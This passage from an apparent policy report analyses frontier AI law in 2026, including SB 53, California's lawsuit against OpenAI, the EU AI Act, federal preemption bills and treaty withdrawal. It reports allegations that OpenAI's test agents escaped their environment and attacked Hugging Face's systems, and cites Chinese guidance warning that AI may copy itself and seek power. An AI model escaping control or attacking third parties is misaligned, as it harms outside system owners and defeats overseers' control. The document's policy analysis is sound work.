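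A small amendment extending the clause on loss of control to property damage could have made the attack reportable, because the cost of investigating and repairing Hugging Face's systems might have been enough. The amendment OpenAI requested in August instead concerns conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This would cover the Hugging Face attack but not agents that took over OpenAI's own systems, because OpenAI is not a third party.

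Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead. He has a good case on incident reporting. The vetoed bill would have given developers 72 hours to report a critical failure of their controls, or a model acting autonomously without a user's request, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. It did not require the model to have deceived anyone. OpenAI could still have disputed that the risk had increased.

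### California's investigation and lawsuit

In September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. His office served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September and was continuing to monitor the rest of the industry's compliance with California law, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The same day, Bonta said at a conference that his office was also looking "very closely" at Anthropic.

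A coalition of state attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that such tests were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The request had no legal force. OpenAI did pause training and evaluation of its most capable models for part of September, but it set the terms of the pause itself.

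California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, removed protections that it builds into its public products, and missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring.

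Bonta wrote that OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. This may be the most important allegation for judging how well disclosure laws can work, because the state will struggle to check any of a company's safety claims if the company withholds details of its incidents. None of the allegations has been proved. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the state was singling out one company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and would keep working with the Attorney General's office.

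The complaint is based on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone with a device connected to the internet.

The state's complaint is not based on SB 53. Its caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's section on nuisance. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary on the forum LessWrong, lists no violation of SB 53 among those the state alleges. The state could have tried to include one indirectly, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. According to Vinyas, the state relies on the nuisance as the unlawful act.

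### Why the state used older laws

Some of the allegations closely resemble breaches of SB 53's duty to follow a framework. Bonta accuses OpenAI of ignoring its internal policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports the more specific allegation that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for.

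A claim under SB 53 would still have been harder to win than one under the Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI had published a separate document for legal compliance in May, so it could have argued that the Preparedness Framework no longer bound it. SB 53's ban on false statements also covers only certain subjects and has a good-faith exception. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state has to show only that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public.

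The remedies probably mattered more. SB 53 provides only for fines, but Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, repay money it obtained improperly and surrender profits from the alleged violations. The civil penalty he requests is small by comparison, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI entities he is suing. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the penalty would total $400,000.

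The penalty depends mainly on what the court treats as a violation. If the court counted each person OpenAI misled as a separate violation, the total would be much larger, reaching $500 million for 100,000 customers.

Florida, Texas and a group of eight states have also sued OpenAI, according to Vinyas, though without a law like SB 53. Most of these suits treat ChatGPT's users as the victims, because OpenAI allegedly hid the incidents from them, while California's suit focuses on the wider public and the owners of the systems that the agents attacked. The other states' demands range from disclosure of incidents to a halt on new models until outsiders have verified the safeguards. If a court ordered such a halt, it would impose a duty that no US frontier AI law contains.

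Such an order could take a long time. In a reply to Vinyas's summary, Garrett Baker thought California's case would move too slowly to have any effect unless the state asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a court can issue before trial. The four non-profit groups are also asking for an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53 would not have let them sue for penalties.

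These lawsuits weaken the argument that without frontier AI laws, governments would be powerless after an incident. But the older laws give developers little guidance on how to prevent one. OpenAI could not have learned from the nuisance statute what level of isolation or monitoring it needed, because a court decides that afterwards. A frontier AI law could set such requirements in advance, though SB 53 leaves them to each company's framework.

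### Gathering evidence about compliance

The best-known earlier accusation under SB 53 was the Midas Project's claim in February that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53", according to Fortune (2026). No public case against OpenAI appears to have followed. A court ruling on the disputed wording would have been useful even without a fine, because other companies would have learned from it how precisely to write their own frameworks.

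*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, describes a dilemma in which early rules may entrench bad policies, while late ones may leave society exposed. According to the report, the state hoped SB 53 would ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies check what the companies say.

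The report argues that California has to strengthen the second part by improving its system for evaluating models and making sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The state still has to decide how detailed frameworks must be, which companies to cover, and which incident reports need attention first. The report also calls for California to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, and argues that SB 53 should not be the last US law on advanced AI.

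The Hugging Face attack supports their concern about incident reports. By the state's own reading, SB 53 did not require a report of the attack, the most conspicuous loss of control of the year. Officials learned about it in July because OpenAI chose to announce it. If Bonta's account is right, OpenAI gave them very little when they asked for more, and they still could not verify what had happened in the autumn.

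Three contributors to the report took new jobs after finishing their work on it. One member of the writing group joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another joined Anthropic. A member of the advisory group now works for OpenAI. These moves show how few people have the expertise that both regulators and developers need.

### The AI Office since August

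The EU's AI Office has been less visible than Bonta. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, and in October it published its guidance on responsibility for risk inside companies. A request for information is an early step, because the Commission needs evidence before it can order an evaluation, ask a developer to restrict a model or impose a fine.

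But these requests carry more weight than California's subpoena seems to have had. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer that ignores a formal request or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If a company answered the AI Office with blog posts and heavily redacted messages, the Commission could fine it for that answer alone, up to the same maximum as for a breach of the safety duties.

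The EU Code would also have handled the Hugging Face attack differently. Signatories promise to report serious incidents involving their models, and to do so within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, even if it injures no one. OpenAI has signed the Code, but it could argue that this promise did not cover an experimental model that was not on the EU market. The attack also took place in July, when the AI Act's duties already applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them.

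The AI Office's first four months of enforcement give only a partial picture, because developers have until August 2027 to bring models placed on the market before August 2025 into compliance. Investigations are also confidential at first, so little public action in the autumn could mean that officials found few problems, are still collecting evidence or are reluctant to act.

### Maximum penalties for a company with $20 billion in revenue

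The AI Act's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with worldwide revenue of $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, the maximum would be the 3% figure, $600 million.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of yearly revenue | Time the company needs to earn it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 3% | 11 days |
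| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million each | 0.015% | 79 minutes |
| California, Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation for each defendant | Less than 0.0001% | 4 seconds |

The company would have to commit 600 violations of SB 53, and be fined the maximum for each, to owe as much as it could owe under the AI Act. Ten violations would cost up to $10 million in California and up to $28 million in New York or Illinois. The state maximums are fixed, so they matter less as a company grows, whereas the EU's maximum rises with revenue.

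If keeping a promise in its framework required the company to delay a release for three weeks, and the delay reduced its revenue by 5% during those weeks, it would lose about $58 million. That is 58 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation, but about a tenth of the EU's maximum of $600 million. A company that cared only about money would therefore break its framework in California and might keep its promises in Europe, depending on how likely it thought a large fine was. The Commission must consider the gravity and duration of an infringement, so the fine for a first offence would probably be much lower than the maximum.

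The comparison leaves out injunctions and lost profits, which are the main threats in California's lawsuit. A two-month injunction against testing new models could cost the company more than any fine in the table.

### Records due in 2027

The Hugging Face attack exposed a gap in a definition, and one incident is enough to show that. A year without a known fine under SB 53 is much weaker evidence, because it is consistent with good compliance, weak enforcement or unnoticed breaches. If the duty to follow a framework stopped a company from cutting a test short, outsiders would probably never hear of it. SB 53 also covers nearly all the leading American developers, so there is no good comparison group like the one Bennear used to study toxic chemicals.

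Some of the missing figures should soon be available. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report, using anonymised and combined details, on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must produce a similar report on whistleblowers. The incident figures will show how often companies thought they had something to report, but they will not include the Hugging Face attack unless the state changes its interpretation of the law.

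## How easily the duties can be undone

California's first official figures on AI safety incidents are due in January 2027, but the law that requires them would be fairly easy to undo. The state legislature could repeal it, much as New York's legislature replaced the original RAISE Act three months after the governor signed it. Congress could also override all three states' laws at once, as President Trump wants. The EU's duties are harder to undo because changing the AI Act requires the agreement of the European Parliament and a large majority of member states.

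### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption occurs when US federal law overrides state law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can bar states from legislating on a subject. Courts can also infer preemption from a federal law that does not mention it, for example when a company cannot obey both the federal and the state rule.

A federal law can set a floor or a ceiling. Suppose Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident. If this were a floor, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but if it were a ceiling, New York would have to accept 15 days. Congress could also forbid state rules on incident reporting without creating federal ones, which would leave developers with no legal duty to report incidents.

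SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, as the Constitution would require anyway. It also lets California choose to defer to federal rules on incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal rule that is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule, and breaking that rule would violate SB 53. New York's act has a similar provision. Deferring is much safer for the state than preemption, because the state decides whether the federal rule is good enough and can return to its own rule if the federal one ends.

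### The executive order of December 2025

The first serious attempt to preempt state AI laws failed in mid-2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on those laws that Senator Ted Cruz had tried to add to a budget bill. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that the moratorium would have replaced the state laws with almost nothing.

Trump then tried to act without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and told federal agencies to challenge state laws in the meantime. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so its effect depended on what the agencies did. By late June 2026, they had done little:

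| Step in the order | Agency | Result by late June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A task force to sue states over their AI laws | Justice Department | Set up in January |
| A list of "onerous" state laws | Commerce Department | Overdue since 11 March |
| A notice denying some broadband funds to states on the list | Commerce Department | Overdue since 11 March |
| A statement on when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws | Federal Trade Commission | Overdue since 11 March |
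| A decision on whether to create a federal disclosure standard that preempts state laws | Federal Communications Commission | Waiting for the list |

A White House official promised more progress in the coming months, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). The last step matters most for SB 53, which is largely a disclosure law. But an agency can preempt state law only within the powers Congress has given it, and it is doubtful that Congress has given the FCC, which regulates telephones and broadcasting, power over AI models.

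The task force had one early success, against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. It was the only state law that the order singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). xAI sued on 9 April 2026. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case, and the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. A court blocked enforcement within days, without a trial, and Colorado's legislators went on to advance a narrower replacement.

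The same approach could threaten SB 53. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI argued among other things that Colorado was compelling speech in violation of the First Amendment. That argument might work better against SB 53, whose main purpose is to make companies publish documents. In his order, Trump specifically asked the Commerce Department to look for state laws that compel unconstitutional disclosures. xAI has also challenged a California law on disclosing training data, and a ruling in that case by the federal appeals court that covers California could affect SB 53.

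Lawsuits are a slow way to remove many laws, though. In a commentary for WLF (2026), a pro-business legal foundation, Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom points out that each lawsuit can challenge only one law, and the challenger has to prove that law unconstitutional. Jung thinks only Congress has the authority to preempt state laws broadly.

### The bills in Congress

On 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". Its framework covered seven policy areas, according to Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). Its recommendations had no legal force.

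Several bills took up the idea. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft, released two days before the framework, would preempt state laws that conflict with its provisions. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years but let them regulate how people use AI. A House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not be the basis for productive talks, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). LawAI opposed the draft as written but thought a version with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

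In July the two sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. It limits preemption to three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. This time, however, the bill would put federal duties in their place:

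| | State laws | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content of frameworks | The developer decides, within a list of subjects | The developer decides, subject to federal minimum requirements |
| Yearly compliance audit | Illinois only, from 2028 | All large frontier developers |
| Losing control of a model | In SB 53, reportable only if it causes death or injury | Reportable even if nobody is hurt |
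| Maximum penalty for breaking a framework | $1 million per violation, or $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation per day |
| Power to halt a model | None | Emergency orders by the Secretary of Commerce |
| Whistleblowers | Protected in California and Illinois | No protection in the sponsors' summary |

The federal duties are stronger on most of these points. OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, because a loss of control would be reportable even without any injury. The largest developers would also need a licensed outside organisation to assess whether each model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No state law requires an outsider to make that judgement.

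The *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) would also create a duty to halt by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Provisional orders would last up to 45 days, and final orders would last 90 days unless the Secretary renewed them after making a new finding. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison. The federal government could restrict a model on these grounds only through such orders, so officials could not use export controls as they did in June.

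### Gaps that a replacement could leave

The FRONTIER Act would still weaken oversight in some cases, because its ban on state rules covers more developers than its own duties do. The ban protects anyone who builds an AI model, but the duty to publish a framework applies only to frontier developers that had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. SB 53 requires a framework from a frontier developer that earns $600 million a year but has spent only $800 million on AI in three years. The FRONTIER Act would not require one, and it would stop California from doing so. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would have to publish a framework under the federal bill but not under SB 53.

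The gap could also grow without another vote in Congress. A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the thresholds by regulation, including the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. This power is meant to keep the rules focused on dangerous developers, but an administration hostile to regulation might use it to exempt most of them, and states could not step in.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that preemption would begin immediately, while the market for outside assessors would take years to develop. The group also notes that preemption would now be permanent, whereas the June draft limited it to three years. Congress could avoid the first problem by delaying preemption until the federal rules are in force.

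The bill's wording leaves some state powers in doubt as well. The three preempted subjects do not clearly include SB 53's duty to follow a framework, its whistleblower protections or a ban on dangerous releases like the one New York gave up. A state could argue that all of these survive, although a court might find that such a ban interfered with the federal system of emergency orders. The bill also forbids only "new substantive obligations", so California might claim that its existing duties are not new, although the sponsors plainly intend otherwise.

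State attorneys general could opt in to receive companies' reports and could enforce the federal duties, so California could sue a developer even if the US Attorney General preferred not to. This gives supporters a good answer to the complaint that a single federal law has a single point of failure. The consumer group Public Knowledge, which had criticised the June draft, now backs the bill because of its narrower preemption, according to a release from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office.

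### After the midterm elections

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by early September. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but think they could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) stresses that any bill must survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

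Congress looks unlikely to preempt the state duties before 2029 without putting federal ones in their place, given the new majorities and the Senate's vote in 2025. A bargain is more plausible, because Trump wants preemption and many Democrats want federal safety duties. It would still be hard to reach, since some Democrats reject preemption in any form. If the state laws lose their force in the next two years, it will probably be through such a bargain, and its terms will determine how well the federal duties replace them.

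### Amending the AI Act and the Code

The EU has already postponed parts of the AI Act. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The version adopted in 2026 delayed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027. It kept the duties on developers of general-purpose models and did not postpone their enforcement.

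Removing Article 55 would take the same procedure. The Commission would have to propose it, and both the European Parliament and at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, would have to approve it. No single government can do this, so the duty is better protected against one election than a US state law is. But the procedure can be quick when the institutions agree, as it was for the Omnibus, which took less than a year.

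The Commission can more easily change which models the duties cover. It may adjust the threshold of 10^25 operations by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states object. The Code's drafters wanted such an update. A much higher threshold could exempt dangerous models, although the Commission can still designate individual models as posing systemic risk.

The Code is easier to change than the Act because revising it takes no legislative vote. A redraft can change a lot, as when the final text dropped the "unacceptable" tier that was in the third draft. A revision could restore that tier or weaken Measure 4.2, the promise to proceed only if the risk is acceptable. A company that left the Code would no longer be bound by that promise, but Article 55 would still apply to it.

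### Leaving a treaty

People who want international red lines often assume that a treaty would last longer than a national law. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, gives some support for this. A member may leave without anyone's consent if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain those events.

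Of the roughly 190 members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. It gave notice in March 1993 and suspended the withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and claimed that it had to wait only one more day. Other states disputed this, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The treaty's record of keeping its members is impressive, but this is partly because India, Pakistan and Israel, which all built nuclear weapons, never joined.

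Three months would be a short notice period for an AI treaty. In the example at the start, 10,000 chips took a little under four months to perform 10^26 operations, and a larger cluster would be faster. If a treaty banned training above some limit, a government could prepare the chips and data during the notice period and finish a prohibited model soon afterwards.

Other prohibitions have proved less durable. In 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines outright, because they feared Russia and believed they needed the mines for their security. Governments might also abandon prohibitions on AI if they came to see it as decisive for their security.

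Leaving a treaty can be easier than repealing a statute. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a vote in Congress. A president would need majorities in both chambers to repeal a federal AI law.

A domestic law can also outlast a country's membership in a treaty on the same subject. The Philippines left the International Criminal Court in 2019, but its 2009 law against genocide and crimes against humanity stayed in force. A prohibition is therefore safest when it is in both a treaty and a domestic law, because a government that wants to abandon it must give notice of withdrawal from the treaty and win a legislative vote to repeal the law.

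## Whether matching national rules can do the work of a treaty

If the countries where AI developers work and sell all passed similar laws, they might achieve much of what a treaty would without negotiating one. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, nearly makes this argument. It describes China, the United Arab Emirates and the EU as moving towards testing models for the same few dangers before release, and predicts that most other governments will demand some testing too.

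The full argument that matching laws are enough has five premises:

1. Few companies can build frontier models, and a few governments can reach all of them.
2. The rules of those governments are becoming alike.
3. Strict rules in a large market spread abroad.
4. Regulators can share what they learn.
5. Nothing essential lies outside the rules.

All five are partly true. The last is the weakest, because every existing law leaves out some of the most dangerous uses and developers.

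### Few developers, few governments

The Washington think tank CSIS says in *Toward a Federal Framework* that only a handful of firms have the computing power, expertise and money to keep building larger models. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and around fifteen trained with between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concludes that SB 53 would in practice cover only OpenAI and xAI, which built the three largest models. That is probably too few, because Anthropic had already published a compliance framework for SB 53, but even a generous count would include perhaps a dozen companies.

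Only a few governments have much power over frontier AI developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) names California and the US federal government as the two jurisdictions most able to bind them. China has similar power over its own companies, and the EU can set conditions for anyone who wants to sell there.

However, the number of developers could grow. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from a European research centre on regulation, says frontier models appear concentrated in a few mostly American firms, but that competition could disperse this power over time. Cheaper training would have the same effect. If a company could reach today's dangerous abilities with a tenth of the computing power, it might fall below every threshold in the US laws.

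When only a few countries are involved, parallel laws also depend more heavily on each one taking part. If four governments can together regulate nearly every developer, but one declines to, its companies can keep building models that the others would restrict. A treaty among so few governments should also be easier to negotiate, so the small number does not favour parallel laws over a treaty.

### How alike the rules are

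CSIS compared nine frameworks and found that all include four measures: a written safety framework, its publication, an assessment of the model's risks, and steps to reduce those risks. The frameworks differ on which models and dangers they cover.

Six of the nine texts are US state bills, which share much of their wording. The others are the EU Code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. None is Chinese, so the comparison shows convergence between American states, Europe and the industry, but gives little evidence about China, which has the most developers outside the United States.

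South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is a better test because legislators wrote it independently of both groups. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) explains that the Act covers an AI system that took at least 10^26 operations to train, uses cutting-edge technology, and is likely to have a widespread and significant impact on fundamental rights. The provider must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life, set up a process for managing them, and send the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

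The Korean act therefore combines the American compute threshold with something like the European duty to report to a regulator. But it doesn't define how many deaths or how much damage would make a risk catastrophic, and Shin & Kim mention no level of risk at which a provider must stop. The third condition is also odd for this purpose. A government could argue that a model that could help terrorists make a pathogen threatens a fundamental right, the right to life, but the phrase fits discrimination or surveillance more naturally.

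In *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, Jie (2026) called South Korea the first country to formally establish safety requirements for frontier AI. The EU's duties had applied since the previous August, so the claim is true only because the EU is not a country. The Korean duties have had little force. The largest fine that Shin & Kim list is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is about half a minute of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it will investigate only in very exceptional cases, such as a loss of life.

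The Korean rules may also cover few models. According to The Asia Business Daily, the ministry said in September 2025 that no model anywhere yet met the compute threshold, though it expected some to soon. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* predicts that very few models will ever meet it. That prediction looks wrong for the compute threshold, since Epoch AI had already counted three models that met it by May, but a provider could still use the other two conditions to argue that its model is exempt.

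China worries about some of the same dangers, but its binding rules mostly concern other subjects. Its 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public and address content, personal data, data security and intellectual property. They exclude research and development, and business uses that do not serve the public directly, according to *Navigating China's Regulatory Approach to Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models*. A rule on AI companions took effect in July 2026 (*China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*). Labelling requirements for AI-generated content and rules for particular sectors drove stricter enforcement that year, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). Concordia AI, a safety organisation, judges in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #23* that the article on AI that legislators added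 to the Cybersecurity Law creates no new binding duties for developers.

Loss of control appears in Chinese guidance instead. A safety framework issued under China's internet regulator in September 2024 said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces how later documents developed the idea. Guidelines of May 2026 tell developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and list "operational loss of control" as a security risk.

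The latest version is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. Its preface warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and may move beyond human control, and an appendix sets out principles for grading risks. But the framework is not law. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng, interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), called it a ruler officials can use to measure companies when supervising them. The interviewer credited it with drawing "red lines" on how people download and use open models, but red lines in a guidance document are closer to advice than to prohibitions.

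| | Models covered | What the rule says about catastrophic risk | Who decides how much risk is acceptable | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | Above 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | Four specified systemic risks and any others the developer identifies; no figure for deaths or damage | The developer, which must justify its criteria to the AI Office if it follows the Code | The AI Act binds all; the Code binds nobody who has not signed it |
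| California, New York, Illinois | Above 10^26 operations; frameworks only from developers with revenue over $500 million | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident of a listed kind | The developer | Binding in California; from 2027 in New York and mostly from 2028 in Illinois |
| South Korea | At least 10^26 operations, plus two other conditions | Risks throughout the system's life; no figure for deaths or damage | The provider, which reports its results to the minister | Binding, with a grace period of at least a year |
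| China, binding rules | Mainly services offered to the public | No threshold | Not addressed | Binding |
| China, Framework 3.0 | AI in general, with a separate section on agents | Warnings about loss of control and principles for grading risks | Not fixed by law | Guidance |

The main similarity among the legally binding rules is that none specifies which capabilities would make a model's release unacceptable. Laws can require the same paperwork without setting a common limit, so two developers with very different thresholds could comply with every law in the table.

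GCSP's evidence for convergence has a related weakness, because two of its examples are organisations' own policies, like Anthropic's or OpenAI's, rather than laws. One is a framework that the Shanghai AI Lab wrote with Concordia, and the other is the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. Both require more scrutiny of more capable models. They show that developers in different countries have similar ideas about testing, which could help legislators later.

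Chinese law may move closer to other countries' rules. A senior Foreign Ministry official told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation.

### The Brussels and California effects

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the tendency of EU rules to become worldwide standards without any agreement between governments. It is often cheaper for a company that sells in many countries to make one product that meets the strictest rule than to make several. The effect requires a market too large for companies to give up, a regulator able to enforce a strict rule, customers who cannot move elsewhere, and a product that is impractical to make in different versions for different markets.

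The California effect is a similar idea, which the political scientist David Vogel based on rules for car exhaust. California set stricter limits than the rest of the United States, carmakers met them because they could not ignore its market, and other states adopted the same limits.

Rules can also spread when other legislatures copy them, or when a law applies directly to foreign companies. *EU AI Act: Will there be Brussels effect(s)?* distinguishes both from Bradford's original mechanism, in which companies change their behaviour voluntarily. South Korea's act applies directly to foreign companies, and a provider without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if, for example, more than a million people in Korea use its AI each day. The representative helps submit the safety results for large models.

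Evidence that the AI Act's influence has spread beyond the EU is mixed. The Thomson Reuters Foundation studied almost 3,000 companies and found that nearly half of those citing the act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU, most often in the United States, according to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*. These companies are evidently paying attention to the act, but they may cite it because they have to comply with it in Europe. The study also covers firms that use AI, very few of which build frontier models. Some companies had responded to EU rules by making separate versions for Europe, according to the same article.

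Legislatures have been slower to follow the EU's AI Act. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, published by the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, argues that the act has few imitators because it combines several kinds of regulation in one complicated statute and imposes high upfront compliance costs. South Korea did copy a foreign compute threshold, but it chose the American one, which is ten times Europe's.

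CSIS explains the similarities differently. It traces the compute threshold to an executive order President Biden signed in 2023, and finds that the frameworks then developed together because the same people worked on them. Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and then helped lead the drafting of the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice-chair for the Code and co-wrote the report that led to SB 53. The same few companies lobbied in every jurisdiction. If CSIS is right, the similarities are little evidence of whether a strict rule in one place will lead others to tighten theirs. CSIS also calls the shared measures a minimum that all these participants could accept.

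When places copy a popular model law, as in the California effect, standards can fall as well as rise. In New York, California's text replaced a stricter bill that had included a ban on unsafe releases. *AI regulation*, an article that models how regulators and companies respond to one another, describes another way standards can fall, in which companies share part of their gains with places that agree to regulate lightly.

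Frontier models also fit Bradford's conditions less well than cars or chemicals do, because a developer can release the same model at different times in different countries. Suppose a new model would earn $10 million a day worldwide, including $2 million from the EU, and an EU rule requires safeguards that take 60 days to finish. Delaying the launch everywhere would cost the developer $600 million in revenue, compared with $120 million for a delay only in the EU, so it would probably launch elsewhere first. Meta did something like this in 2024, when it said it would withhold a forthcoming model from the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable.

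A rule about training would be more likely to spread. If the EU required a change to the model itself, and building it in from the start cost $50 million while making a separate European model cost $300 million, the developer would make one model for everyone. Testing rules work in much the same way, since a company that has tested a model for EU regulators already knows the results when it launches in Texas. Measure 4.2 of the EU Code could also have effects abroad, because a developer that told the AI Office a model's risk was unacceptable would have trouble explaining to an American court why it had sold that model in the United States.

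Neither effect applies to a developer that sells no product. For example, a company that uses its most capable model only for its own research loses no European customers by ignoring European rules. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) argues more generally that the EU's influence was easier to see when it regulated online shops and social media, which need users.

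### What regulators can share

New York's incident reports would be more useful if other states could read them. Narayan proposes sharing them on a secure platform that financial regulators already use. If a developer reported an escaped agent to New York within 72 hours but took the full 15 days that California allows, California could learn about it from New York up to 12 days earlier than from the company. A state with no frontier AI law could learn about incidents that it would otherwise never hear of officially.

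Foreign governments have reasons to want the same information. Singer, Bateman and colleagues expect many to ask for assurance that a model has been properly tested for safety, or for a report when a model causes serious harm inside their borders. If regulators exchanged test methods as well, a small country could benefit from evaluations it could not afford to run.

But regulators can share only what the law lets them collect. California did not consider the attack on Hugging Face reportable under SB 53, so even a complete exchange of SB 53 reports would have left it out. Reports from different places would also cover different kinds of incidents. Signatories to the EU Code must report a serious incident involving a death within ten days, and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two. California would treat a single death as reportable only in certain circumstances. Officials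 comparing the two sets of reports could easily mistake a broader definition for a worse safety record.

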